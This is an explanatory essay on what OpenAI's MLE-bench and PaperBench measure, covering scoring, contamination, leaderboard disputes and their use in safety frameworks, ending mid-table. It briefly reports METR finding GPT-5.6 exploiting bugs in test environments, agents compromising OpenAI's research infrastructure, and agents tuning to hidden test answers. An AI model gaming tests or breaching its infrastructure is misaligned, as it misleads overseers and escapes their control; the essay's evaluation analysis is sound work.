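# What OpenAI's MLE-bench and PaperBench measure, according to their authors and critics

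## Why OpenAI built the two benchmarks and how it uses their scores

OpenAI researchers published MLE-bench in October 2024 and PaperBench in April 2025. Both are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method for comparing AI systems. In MLE-bench, an AI system tries to score well enough for a medal in past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate machine-learning model. In PaperBench, it tries to reproduce the results of published machine-learning papers from scratch, without the authors' code.

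Both benchmarks test agents, which are language models that work through many steps by themselves, running code and using tools. A program called a scaffold prompts the model, gives it tools and organises its attempts, so a score always reflects both the model and the scaffold. Much of the agent's work in both tests is ML engineering, which means preparing data and writing, training and debugging machine-learning models for a goal someone else has set. ML engineering is one part of AI R&D, the research and engineering that produces new AI systems.

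### The hope and the fear

A laboratory that can hand AI R&D to agents can expect faster and cheaper research, perhaps in other fields too. OpenAI expects AI to speed up materials science, drug development and climate modelling. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI also argues that an automated AI researcher could improve safety by working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers intend, and by building defences against dangerous agents.

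The fear comes from the same ability. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, describes an end point called recursive self-improvement, at which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic says that it has not reached this point and that reaching it is not inevitable, but that it could happen before most institutions are ready. Safety work would then have to speed up as much as everything else, and OpenAI says it cannot assume this will happen. OpenAI also warns that more capable systems can be harder to monitor. It had a recent reason to say so. In July 2026, it discovered that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the service on which it ran training.

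A rising score on a test of AI R&D is therefore both good and bad news. How good or bad depends largely on what one takes the score to mean, and three claims about its meaning are easy to confuse.

Using a benchmark score to judge risk involves three claims. The first is that the test measures skill, so that an agent with many medals is good at ML engineering and has not, for example, memorised old solutions. The second is that people at AI laboratories use this skill when they make new systems. The third is that a given score shows how near a model is to speeding up AI development by a dangerous amount. Evidence for one claim does not automatically support the others. An agent could be superb at Kaggle competitions even if frontier laboratories had little use for that skill, and a skill they used every day might still change little if the slow part of research lay elsewhere.

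In the papers that introduced MLE-bench and PaperBench, OpenAI offers each benchmark as a measure for three companies' safety policies: its own Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Each policy ties the precautions a company takes to what its models can do.

The use of the scores is easiest to follow in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023 as a guide for spotting progress in dangerous capabilities and planning a response. The framework covers biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and it has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High triggers a set of safeguards. At Critical, as the cybersecurity case has shown, OpenAI requires safeguards even for use inside the company. For AI self-improvement, High means a model equivalent to a performant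 mid-career research engineer. A model could in principle reach that threshold without ever having a research idea of its own, so tests of engineering fit High more naturally than they fit broader talk of automating research.

### Ruling High out

With each major release, OpenAI publishes a system card, a report on the model's safety testing. The *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, reports four tests of self-improvement. In one, OpenAI PRs, the agent has to reproduce code changes that OpenAI employees made, and hidden tests check the result. Two others are reduced versions of MLE-bench and PaperBench. OpenAI ran 30 of MLE-bench's 75 Kaggle competitions, drawn from those with smaller data and shorter running times, and 10 of PaperBench's 20 papers, each needing less than 10 gigabytes of outside data.

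The remaining test, OpenAI-Proof Q&A, consists of 20 problems from real work at OpenAI, each of which had delayed a major project by at least a day. Some had influenced large training runs or product launches. The agent receives the code and the records of the runs, and must explain problems such as an unexpected drop in performance or a subtle bug. It gets one graded attempt. The best model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, scored 8%. OpenAI concluded from the four tests that it could rule out GPT-5.2 having reached the High threshold.

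OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) reaches the same conclusion from fewer tests. It keeps OpenAI-Proof Q&A, where the best score was 8.33%, this time from GPT-5.2-Codex. It also keeps the 30-competition MLE-bench, on which GPT-5.4 did significantly better than the models OpenAI compared it with. Monorepo-Bench, also built on code changes in a large internal repository, replaces OpenAI PRs. The system card drops PaperBench, published eleven months earlier, and OpenAI gives no reason.

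If any model at the High threshold would score at least *t* on a test, because the job requires the skill, then a score below *t* does "rule out" High. A score above *t* doesn't show that a model has reached High, because the model has one of the skills of a research engineer and may lack the rest. OpenAI makes this point about its cybersecurity tests, where it calls excellent results on all of them "necessary but not sufficient" for High. It is less explicit about self-improvement, but the same reasoning applies.

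In cybersecurity, OpenAI has taken precautions without requiring proof that a model has a dangerous capability. It treated GPT-5.4 as High, while acknowledging that it was not certain the model had the capability, because the model had passed every warning threshold and OpenAI could no longer rule the capability out. Early tests of a later model, GPT-6 Astra, similarly led OpenAI to announce that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". A high score is therefore a reason for precaution, though it proves little about what the model can do.

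A low score may not show that a model lacks a capability. OpenAI repeatedly writes in its system cards that its evaluations give a lower bound on capability, since a better scaffold, further training or a longer run might bring out more. Ruling out a capability requires an upper bound. If a model scored 8% but might have scored 40% with a better scaffold, the 8% rules out much less than it seems to. OpenAI addresses one version of this problem in biology, where it counts every refusal to answer as a success to get a cautious upper estimate. It makes no comparable allowance in its self-improvement results for a weak scaffold or a run that ended too soon.

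The test also has to be passable. When OpenAI reviewed OpenAI-Proof Q&A in 2026, it found that some of the problems could not be solved under the test's conditions, though it does not say how many, and it dropped the test from the card for GPT-5.6. The 8% score therefore partly reflected the test rather than the models. One piece of evidence for the exclusion was weaker than it looked in two successive cards, but OpenAI had other results to go on, and the finding does not show that GPT-5.2 was the equal of a mid-career engineer.

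### What replaced the two benchmarks

The GPT-5.6 card, from mid-2026, introduced a new set of five tests. OpenAI said it made the change both because of the faulty questions and because models were nearing the top score on Monorepo-Bench. Once nearly every new model passes a test, the test can no longer rule anything out, so a company that relies on tests for that purpose has to keep finding harder ones.

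Four of the five evaluations are not directly based on MLE-bench or PaperBench, and they are closer to OpenAI's daily work. The Internal Research Debugging Evaluation contains 41 real bugs from OpenAI experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. In KernelGen 1P, agents write and speed up kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic, for hardware that OpenAI designed. In NanoGPT, agents try to train a small language model to a set quality on a single chip as fast as possible. The score is the share of the baseline training time that the agent saves, and the best human solution scores 72.38%. PostTrainBench Lite gives an agent five hours to improve a raw language model on a chosen benchmark. The agent gets full marks if its result matches that of the version the model's developers had already tuned to follow instructions.

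The fifth is MLE-Bench Revised, so one of the two original benchmarks remains, though much altered. It has 72 problems. OpenAI kept the most informative old competitions and replaced the rest with problems from 2025 and 2026, including the Arc Institute's Virtual Cell Challenge. Agents may now submit up to three times and see their score on the hidden test data, so they can improve between attempts. The scoring has also changed, which I think matters more than the new problems for comparing results over time.

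In the original MLE-bench, a bronze medal meant that an agent had beaten most of the human entrants. In the revised version, OpenAI first gives AI systems extra computing power to generate a collection of strong solutions, then ranks each new solution against that collection. The score is a percentile among AI-generated solutions only, and it cannot be converted into a medal rate.

None of the five is a successor to PaperBench. The biology part of the cards does include a similar test, ReproBAIT, in which agents rebuild biological AI models from published papers. It is run by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. SecureBio reports in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a version of GPT-6 Astra without the usual refusals reached 83% of the published performance across six tasks.

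Neither GPT-5.5 nor GPT-5.6 reached High in self-improvement. METR, an independent evaluator that estimates how long a software task a model can complete, measured by the time it would take a human, also assessed GPT-5.6. It detected so much cheating by the model, such as exploiting bugs in the test environment, that it did not consider its own estimate robust. Such cheating can also produce a high score without the skill being tested. METR relied instead on other evaluations and on incident reports from OpenAI, and judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI R&D.

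OpenAI ran the same five tests on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and it also fell short of High, possibly by a small margin. It scored 78.05% on research debugging, or 32 of the 41 bugs. OpenAI places this score below its indicative threshold, so the model missed that threshold by at most nine bugs.

Eleven weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, stated that GPT-6.2 Astra "meets" the High threshold for self-improvement. This is a firmer claim than saying that OpenAI could not rule it out. Astra was the first model at that level that OpenAI had released to the public, while GPT-6.2 Sol stayed below the threshold. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) praised OpenAI for admitting the result but doubted that the added monitoring and alignment checks would be enough when they were most needed.

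### Watching the researchers instead

Another way to find out whether AI speeds up AI research is to look at a laboratory that already uses it. OpenAI published figures from its own laboratory in September 2026, three days after the GPT-6 Astra card. It reports that by mid-August its research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had worked less in total than humans. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computation a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000.

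These figures are relevant by definition, because the tasks are ones researchers wanted done. But they measure effort, which is a poor guide to progress, since an agent that spends the night on a dead end adds as much to the 3.1 as one that finds the bug. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown greatly. It expects the overall pace of research to lag behind such metrics as the work that agents cannot do becomes the bottleneck.

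The data on success are closer to what a benchmark measures. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed researchers' requests, and found that success rates generally rose between January and July across several levels of difficulty. But over the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Nobody corrects the agent partway through MLE-bench or PaperBench, so an agent could score badly there and still be very useful to a researcher who checks on it every hour.

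OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work, using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI. The scheme covers deciding what to work on, designing, building, running and analysing experiments, and communicating the findings. Every category grew between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and technical help and monitoring runs grew notably. High-level planning remained a very small share, and people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

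Based on these measurements, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the same week, it rated its best released model below the level of a mid-career research engineer. The two statements are compatible, since an intern is expected to do less than an engineer, but they suggest that a good part of the acceleration can arrive while a model is still officially below the threshold.

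## MLE-bench: winning medals in past Kaggle competitions

Kaggle competitions make a convenient benchmark because human results already exist. A company or research group posts a dataset and a prediction problem, teams submit predictions for data whose answers they cannot see, and Kaggle ranks them by a fixed metric. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury et al., 2024) turns 75 finished competitions into tasks that an agent can attempt offline, and compares the agent's scores with the original leaderboards.

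### Choosing and rebuilding the competitions

MLE-bench started from 5,673 completed Kaggle competitions. Excluding Community Competitions, which are vetted less rigorously, left 586. At least two machine-learning engineers from leading AI companies then screened each competition in the final set. Winning a medal had to require modern ML engineering, the description had to specify the problem well enough to solve it, and the metric had to be computable locally. The answer had to be a plain table of predictions in CSV format. The team also avoided datasets widely used outside Kaggle and competitions whose training and test data came from different distributions.

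The rule about distributions matters because Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret even after a competition ends. In those cases the team made a new test set from part of the public training data, usually 10%, and checked that Kaggle's example submission scored about the same on the original and new test sets. Some of the new test sets are tiny. The Vesuvius Challenge, where entrants look for ink in ancient scrolls, had three public training samples, and one of them became the whole test set. Chan and colleagues expected their scores to be comparable with the human ones "especially on average".

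MLE-bench also groups its competitions by the estimated time an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, excluding model training time. It rates 22 competitions as low complexity (under two hours), 38 as medium (two to ten hours) and 15 as high (more than ten hours). The low-complexity competitions form a subset called MLE-bench Lite, which is cheaper to run.

In a standard run, the agent has 24 hours, the competition's description and data, and a machine with one Nvidia A10 GPU. It must train a model to make the predictions rather than write them from its own knowledge, and it may not look up other people's solutions. It can submit its file of predictions to a checker any number of times, but the checker reports only whether the format is valid. A grading program then scores the final file and finds where it would have ranked on the competition's private leaderboard,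 which Kaggle uses for final rankings. Running all 75 competitions once can take 1,800 GPU hours.

### What earns a medal

The agent gets whatever medal its score would have earned in the original competition. Kaggle's cut-offs depend on the number of teams. With 1,000 teams or more, bronze goes to the top 10%, silver to the top 5%, and gold to the top ten places plus one more for every 500 teams. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) gives the example of the LMSYS Chatbot Arena contest, which had 1,688 teams and awarded gold down to 13th place.

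The medal cutoffs are looser in small contests. With fewer than 250 teams, the top 40% earn at least a bronze, so an agent can win a medal by finishing 20th out of 50, whereas finishing 160th out of 1,500 earns no medal.

MLE-bench's main score, the medal rate, is the share of attempts that earn any medal. It gives no credit for a near miss, and a few easy leaderboards can heavily influence it when the set of tasks is small. *MLE-World* (2026) illustrates this with an experiment on 17 tasks, in which a single contest with 50 teams supplied 17 of the 31 gold medals and 12 tasks supplied none. One method beat another by 9.8 points in gold medals but trailed it by 4.4 points in the average share of human entries beaten. The full benchmark is steadier because, with three runs on each of 75 competitions, one extra medal moves the medal rate by only 0.4 points.

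### The results in 2024

At first, results depended heavily on the scaffold. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of attempts with AIDE, which was built for Kaggle competitions and searches through a tree of possible solutions. With two general-purpose scaffolds, OpenHands and MLAB, it won medals in 4.4% and 0.8% of attempts. Chan and colleagues found that agents using those two tended to stop early, sometimes after a few minutes, whereas AIDE kept prompting the model to improve its score.

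The best combination, OpenAI's o1-preview with AIDE, won medals in 16.9% of the competitions. More than half of those medals were gold. An agent that climbed the human leaderboard gradually would likely win more bronze, so the high share of gold is probably due partly to old or unusual contests in which a modern method goes straight to the top. The agents won medals in competitions from 2013 to 2022 and struggled with later ones, although those were often also harder.

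More time helped a little: GPT-4o rose from 8.7% to 11.8% when it had 100 hours. A second graphics processor made no clear difference, and the logs that the team read showed no attempt to use it. More attempts helped much more. The team measured this with a quantity called pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts wins a medal:

pass@k = average over competitions of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

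Here *n* is the number of runs on a competition, *c* is the number that won a medal, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the chance that *k* runs picked at random all fail. For example, if an agent makes four runs and one wins a medal, three of the six possible pairs of runs contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5, while pass@1 is 0.25.

On this measure, o1-preview's score rose from 16.9% with one attempt to 34.1% with eight. GPT-4o needed six attempts to match o1-preview's single-attempt score.

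A user who runs eight attempts still has to choose which one to submit. In slides for the 2025 ICLR conference, Chan and colleagues defended the eight-attempt measure by arguing that an automatic metric lets one run many attempts and keep the best. But the real test answers are hidden, so the agent has to choose by its own validation score, an estimate from data it has set aside. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) found that when agents chose among independent attempts this way, the share of human entries they beat was on average 6.8 percentage points lower than if they had chosen the best attempt. The 34.1% is therefore an upper limit on what o1-preview could have achieved by submitting one of its eight answers.

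### Had the models seen the answers?

Winning solutions to Kaggle competitions are public, and often come with long explanations by the winners. A model trained on them may win a medal by recalling them. Chan and colleagues looked for this contamination in two ways.

OpenAI's researchers first measured how familiar GPT-4o's base model was with each competition. They took the competition's main page and its five most popular discussion posts, and calculated the average probability the model gave to each successive token (a word or piece of a word). High probabilities suggest that the model has seen the text before. They found no correlation between familiarity and performance. They then rewrote all 75 competition descriptions to remove the competition's name, mentions of Kaggle and all nonessential text. GPT-4o scored 8.4% on the rewritten versions and 8.5% on the originals.

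These results are evidence against crude memorisation, but they have limits. The margins of error are wide enough to hide a real drop of about two points, which would be a quarter of GPT-4o's score. Some of the rewriting was also mild. In the one printed example, about magnetic interactions between atoms, the new description keeps the original file names, column names and even sample ID numbers, so a model that knew the competition could still recognise it. Both checks used GPT-4o, and the team did not guarantee that the results would hold for later models. The team also ran a plagiarism detector, which found no copied code, but acknowledged that the reuse of a high-level strategy is hard to detect.

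In 2026, BenMyoung submitted scores for Cobra Agent, a system from the company Dalpha, in *Add DALPHA MLE-Bench Results*. The scores would have put it first on the benchmark's public leaderboard. It had won a medal in AI4Code, a contest to put the cells of a programming notebook in order, where no other agent had reached bronze. A reader found six design choices in the published code that matched the winning human solution from 2022, with a newer language model swapped in. The reader did not allege cheating, and said a model trained on public Kaggle pages could plausibly reproduce the approach. BenMyoung said the agent had not searched the web. If both are right, Cobra Agent broke no rule, but the medal is still weak evidence of how it would do on a new problem.

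In *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an agent advice drawn from the winning solutions to 148 competitions, then tested it on 12 others that could not have influenced the advice. The advice more than doubled the agent's average normalised score. Human competitors also learn from past winners, so using such advice is a legitimate skill. But many of the agents on MLE-bench use web search or ready-made knowledge bases, and their developers usually do not report whether these exclude material from the competition the agent is trying to win.

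### From 17% to 70%

OpenAI keeps a public leaderboard for the benchmark on the code-sharing site GitHub. Selected entries up to mid-February 2026 show how fast scores rose. The figures are medal rates in per cent.

| Date | Agent | Underlying model | Low | High | All 75 | Marked for leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AIDE | o1-preview | 35.9 | 11.7 | 17.1 | no |
| May 2025 | R&D-Agent | o1-preview | 48.2 | 18.7 | 22.4 | no |
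| September 2025 | R&D-Agent | GPT-5 | 68.2 | 22.2 | 35.1 | no |
| December 2025 | ML-Master 2.0 | DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | 75.8 | 42.2 | 56.4 | no |
| February 2026 | MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 80.3 | 42.2 | 61.3 | no |
| February 2026 | LoongFlow | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 77.3 | 40.0 | 62.7 | yes |
| February 2026 | Disarray | four models from three companies | 90.9 | 71.1 | 77.8 | yes |

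Disarray's 77.8% was the highest score. The best unmarked entries, MLEvolve and another agent, PiEvolve, both scored 61.3%. Later that month, Famou-Agent 2.0 raised the unmarked record to 64.4%. In August 2026, a Huawei team reported in *ScienceFlow* (2026) a score of 70.2% on all 75 competitions within 24 hours, which it said was 4.92 points above the best earlier result it knew of.

The leakage mark covers two different problems. Some tasks have label leakage, a flaw in the files that lets an agent read the answers it is supposed to predict. The other problem is agents using feedback from the hidden test, as Disarray and LoongFlow did. After *Add LoongFlow MLE-Bench Results (Open Source)* (hundredwz, 2026) submitted LoongFlow's scores, a critic pointed out that the agent graded each new solution against the real test answers and used the result to decide which solutions to develop further.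 Doing this for 24 hours fits the agent's solutions to the test answers. Kaggle entrants can't do this, because the scores they see during a competition come from a public leaderboard, while a private one determines the medals.

OpenAI's maintainers first accepted both entries, then moved them to a separate table. But the mark depended on developers disclosing what they had done. In March 2026 a GitHub user who had checked the published code reported that Famou-Agent also rewarded solutions for their hidden test scores. Its developers had said that it used only validation data, and BenMyoung noted that the published code belonged to an earlier version. The same user found complete code for only 15 of the 28 entries on the main table. The 61.3% figure is probably a safer guide to what agents could do in early 2026 than any higher score, though MLEvolve also came with a ready-made knowledge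 base.

The maintainers list problems with 11 of the 75 competitions. Four of the competitions leak answers. In one, on predicting whether requests for free pizza on Reddit succeeded, the data include a field for the username of the person who gave the pizza. In another, on locating smartphones by satellite, an extra file makes a perfect score trivial. An agent that won all four medals by exploiting the leaks, and would otherwise have won none of them, would gain 5.3 points. The leaks alone therefore cannot explain Disarray's lead of more than 16 points over MLEvolve.

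In three more competitions, the top score is so close to the median that a tiny change in the predictions can decide the medal. The remaining four have faults in how OpenAI prepared the data. In a speech-recognition task, for example, the same speakers appear in both the training and the test recordings.

The maintainers postponed the repairs to avoid invalidating existing scores, and promised a second version of the benchmark with all the fixes. They asked entrants to keep the faulty tasks in their totals until then. On 24 April 2026 they paused new submissions, and in October Jin and colleagues still described the leaderboard as paused. Researchers have kept using the old version. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, from November 2026, uses ten competitions, including the pizza task with its data unchanged. OpenAI now runs a revised test for its system cards, but this does not correct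 the old results.

Without a working leaderboard, nobody routinely checks new claims. warlockee (2026), in *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)*, reported that an agent called Orze won 20 medals out of 22 in a single run. Citing a fault in the grader, warlockee left out a competition on New York taxi fares, in which Orze won no medal, and instead counted a gold medal in Spaceship Titanic, which is not one of the 22. Across the official 22 competitions, Orze won 19 medals, or 86.4%.

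### Beating people who had older tools

Agents and human teams earn their medals under very unequal conditions. Human teams had weeks or months, often used their own hardware, and could submit up to five times a day and see a score each time. An agent has one day and sees no score. On the other hand, an agent in 2026 can download a trained model that did not exist when the competition took place. Chan and colleagues told their ICLR audience that comparisons with the human baselines were "not apples-to-apples".

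The agents on the leaderboard also differ in running time, from 12 to 36 hours, and in hardware, from a single older V100 processor to two much faster H100s. For this reason, *Praxist* (2026), which presents another agent, does not compare its results with the leaderboard. Disarray combined models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Combining models is a fair way to test what current technology can do on Kaggle, and human teams pool their efforts too, but the score cannot be credited to any one model. That is a serious drawback for a company deciding whether its own new model is dangerous.

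A purpose-built scaffold raises a similar doubt, because its designers have built some of their own knowledge of how to win into it. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, found that the same base model could perform dramatically differently in different scaffolds. They were training fairly small models, and the effect seems to fade with stronger ones. Brilliantov and colleagues gave several recent models the same hardware and 24 hours on 30 of the competitions, and compared four elaborate scaffolds with a single plain coding session, in which the model read files, wrote code and ran it. With every frontier model they tried, the plain session did at least as well as the scaffolds. One scaffold came out ahead only with the smaller Gemma 4 31B, and not clearly. This makes it more likely that much of the rise in scores since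 2024 reflects better models and not just better scaffolds.

### What the authors claim for it

Chan and colleagues' most modest claim is that MLE-bench is a robust measure of "real-world progress in autonomous ML engineering agents". The evidence for this is decent, since an agent has to get a whole pipeline working on real data without help, and the rise from 17% to more than 60% is too large for the known faults to explain. The trouble with the leaderboard makes it harder to accept that the measure is robust.

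The MLE-bench paper also says that the tasks reflect a core set of the day-to-day skills of ML engineers in frontier laboratories. It bases this on the judgement of the engineers who screened the competitions and offers no study of what ML engineers in those laboratories do. Preparing data, managing long training runs and finding out why a model performs badly are surely part of the job, but the subject matter of the competitions is less like the laboratories' work. Of the 22 competitions in the Lite set, eight are about classifying images, and none falls under the benchmark's categories for training or fine-tuning language models. The team called for more tests specific to the work of researchers who train large language models.

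MLE-bench makes its boldest claim in its ethics statement, which says that a model that does well on much of the benchmark can probably carry out "many open-ended ML tasks". But its limitations section acknowledges that the tasks "don't cover the full spectrum of capabilities required for AI R&D". Kaggle supplies a clear problem, a clean dataset and a metric to improve, while researchers may start with none of these and have to work them out themselves.

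The two passages are consistent if "open-ended" means only that nobody tells the agent which method to use. Kaggle competitions are open-ended in that sense, and Chan and colleagues describe their tasks as often more open-ended than those of SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to existing software. But the ethics statement is about agents that could improve their own training code and advance frontier models much faster than human researchers can. Such an agent would also have to decide which question to pursue and what would count as an answer, and in a Kaggle competition both are already set. Agents have now solved a large fraction of MLE-bench by any reasonable reading, so the prediction can be tested, but only on tasks that leave those decisions to the agent.

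## PaperBench: reproducing published papers from scratch

Unlike in a Kaggle competition, an agent replicating a published paper gets no prepared dataset and no single number to improve, and it has to work out which programs the experiments need before writing them. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) sets this task for 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences. All 20 were Spotlights or Orals, which the conference selected from its accepted papers. They cover 12 topics, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Starace and colleagues estimate that an expert would need at least several days to replicate any of them.

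### From a paper to a score

The agent starts with the paper, a set of instructions and an addendum, in which the paper's authors clarify vague points and mark some parts as out of scope. It may browse the web but may not look at the authors' code or other replications on a list of banned sites. Starace and colleagues searched the agents' logs for those sites and disqualified 10 of 646 runs.

The agent must hand in a folder of code with a script that runs all its experiments. The testers then copy the folder to a fresh machine with one A10 GPU and run the script, which makes it harder for an agent to pass off numbers copied from the paper as its own results. In the 2025 experiments, a script could run for up to 12 hours, but the average run lasted 5.5 minutes. That is very short for experiments of this kind, and suggests that most agents attempted only a small part of the paper or that their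 scripts crashed.

A language model, called the judge, then grades the submission against a rubric, a weighted tree of requirements that the agent never sees. Two research engineers drafted each rubric and revised it with one of the paper's authors, which took several weeks. They started from a broad goal, such as reproducing the core contributions, and split it into smaller requirements until an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes. The judge marks each of these smallest requirements as pass or fail.

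The requirements come in three types:

- **Code Development:** the source code appears to contain a correct implementation of some part of the method. In one reinforcement-learning paper, for example, the code has to sort rewards into 32 bins.
- **Execution:** running the script actually carried out a particular experiment.
- **Result Match:** the output agrees with a finding in the paper, for example that a forecasting method gets less accurate in every setup when one component is removed. The numbers need not be identical, as long as they show the same trend within a reasonable margin.

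Starace and colleagues acknowledge that Result Match requirements would be enough on their own, since matching the results is what replication means. They added the other two types to give partial credit. Each branch of the tree gets the weighted average of the scores below it:

score = sum of (weight × score) for each item below / sum of the weights

Suppose a paper makes two contributions, with weights of 3 and 1. The first is graded on writing correct code (weight 1), running it (weight 1) and matching the paper's result (weight 2). The agent writes and runs the code but doesn't match the result, and it fails the second contribution entirely. The first contribution scores (1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 50%, so the agent's Replication Score is (3 × 50% + 1 × 0%) / 4 = 37.5%, even though it reproduced none of the paper's results.

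The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 requirements: 3,674 for code, 4,076 for execution and 566 for results. Results make up about 7% of the requirements, but not necessarily 7% of the score, because requirements have different weights. The main score is a plain average over the papers, so a paper with 1,963 requirements counts as much as one with 69.

Starace and colleagues admit that 20 papers is a small number, but reply that the agents face thousands of individual requirements. This only partly answers the concern, because requirements within a paper tend to pass or fail together. For example, an agent that cannot load a dataset will fail every experiment that uses it.

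### Which papers got in

GPT-4o did the first round of filtering, and the team then read the remaining papers. They excluded pure theory and position papers because these have no substantial experiments to repeat. They also excluded papers that mainly present new software, need data from human participants, depend on closed models such as GPT-4, or train a model across several machines. A paper had to contain enough detail for someone to replicate it from the text.

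The team also dropped a paper if at least 75% of its authors had affiliations that made collaboration unlikely, such as commercial laboratories. Of the 42 authors the team contacted, 20 agreed to help.

These rules are sensible for a test that has to be fair and affordable, but they exclude much of the research closest to the AI development that PaperBench is meant to help monitor. Frontier laboratories depend on large training runs that use many machines, and the people who know most about those runs work at commercial laboratories.

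PaperBench's replication tasks are tidier than usual. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, points out that replication is often more straightforward when the research is well specified, as it probably is in these ICML papers. Someone replicating an ordinary paper also has no addendum, and may have to guess at a missing setting or ask the authors, who may not reply.

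### Agents and people in 2025

Starace and colleagues gave six models up to 12 hours per paper, with three runs on each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with an average Replication Score of 21.0%, followed by OpenAI's o1 with 13.2%. The other four, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, scored between 2.6% and 6.0%. The version published at ICML in 2025 kept 21.0% as its headline figure.

o1 scored higher than that with a different scaffold. In the first setup, every model except Claude often stopped early, either saying it had finished or giving up on a problem. The team therefore tried a second scaffold, IterativeAgent, which removed the option to stop and told the model to take one step at a time. With it, o1 rose to 24.4% while Claude fell to 16.1%, so the ranking of the two models depended on the scaffold. The team expected better scaffolds to raise scores further.

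The scores by type of requirement are more informative than the totals. All figures are percentages.

| Attempt | Code | Execution | Results | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, standard scaffold | 35.4 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 21.0 |
| o1, standard scaffold | 19.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| o1, IterativeAgent | 43.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 24.4 |
| o1, IterativeAgent, 36 hours | 42.4 | 7.4 | 1.4 | 26.0 |
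| Best human attempts, three papers only | 72.4 | 20.4 | 8.9 | 41.4 |

The agents earned nearly all their points by writing code that looked right. They rarely got it to run as the rubric required, and almost never reproduced a finding. Claude scored 35.4% on code and almost nothing on the other parts, for 21.0% overall, so code must make up somewhat more than half of the total weight. On that rough estimate, an agent could write perfect code, run none of it, and still score higher than the best human attempts.

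The eight human participants had a PhD in machine learning or were studying for one. They worked part-time over four weeks and could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. Participants chose the papers they felt most confident about, and three people attempted each of four papers. After a week, only the best of the three attempts at each paper continued. On the three papers with 48 hours of work, the best attempts averaged 41.4%, compared with 26.6% for o1.

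The comparison favors the humans somewhat, because it sets their best attempt out of three against o1's average over three runs. But that does not easily explain the difference in how the scores grew. o1 took an early lead because it could produce a lot of code while the humans were still reading. After the first hour its score barely rose, and the humans passed it after about a day. Starace and colleagues conclude that o1 wrote code quickly but could not work out how to improve what it had. An agent in a Kaggle competition can at least calculate a validation score and try to raise it, but in PaperBench it has no such score and must notice for itself what is missing.

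### How good is the judge?

Experts needed tens of hours to grade a single attempt, which is why Starace and colleagues handed the job to OpenAI's o3-mini, at about $66 per submission. To check it, they graded replications of five papers by hand and compared the verdicts. The judge's F1 score was 0.83. F1 combines precision, the share of the judge's passes that were deserved, with recall, the share of deserved passes that it gave:

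F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect judge would score 1, and random guessing scored 0.49. The judge's accuracy was also 0.83, so it disagreed with the experts on roughly one requirement in six.

That is less alarming for a total than for a single verdict, because wrong passes and wrong failures partly cancel out over hundreds of requirements. A consistent lean in one direction would not cancel. If an agent truly meets a share *p* of equally weighted requirements, and the judge wrongly fails a share *m* of those and wrongly passes a share *f* of the rest, the measured score is:

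p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

With *p* at 20% and both error rates at 17%, the agent would score 30.2%, about 1.5 times its true score. The judge clearly did not inflate scores that much for poor work, since it gave o3-mini's own submissions an average of only 2.6%. It may be more likely to give undue credit to polished code that contains a subtle mistake.

The judge was also least reliable on code, where the agents earned most of their points. Its F1 score was 0.72 on code, compared with 0.82 on execution and 0.94 on results. Starace and colleagues considered 0.72 acceptable, but they did not rule out loopholes and called for tests with submissions designed to deceive the judge.

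### The scores of 2026

A full run of o1 on the 20 papers cost about $8,000 in model use, before grading. For researchers with less money, Starace and colleagues released PaperBench Code-Dev, which grades only the Code Development requirements. The judge reads the code, and nobody runs it. On this version, o1 with IterativeAgent scored 43.4%, compared with 24.4% on the full test.

The high scores that two Chinese developers published in 2026 come from Code-Dev. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives scores for four models, averaged over five runs. In August, Alibaba's Qwen team published scores for five more models, averaged over three runs of up to 12 hours with the standard scaffold.

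| Model | Code-Dev score (%) | Source | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 43.4 | Starace and colleagues | o3-mini |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.1 | *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* | not named |
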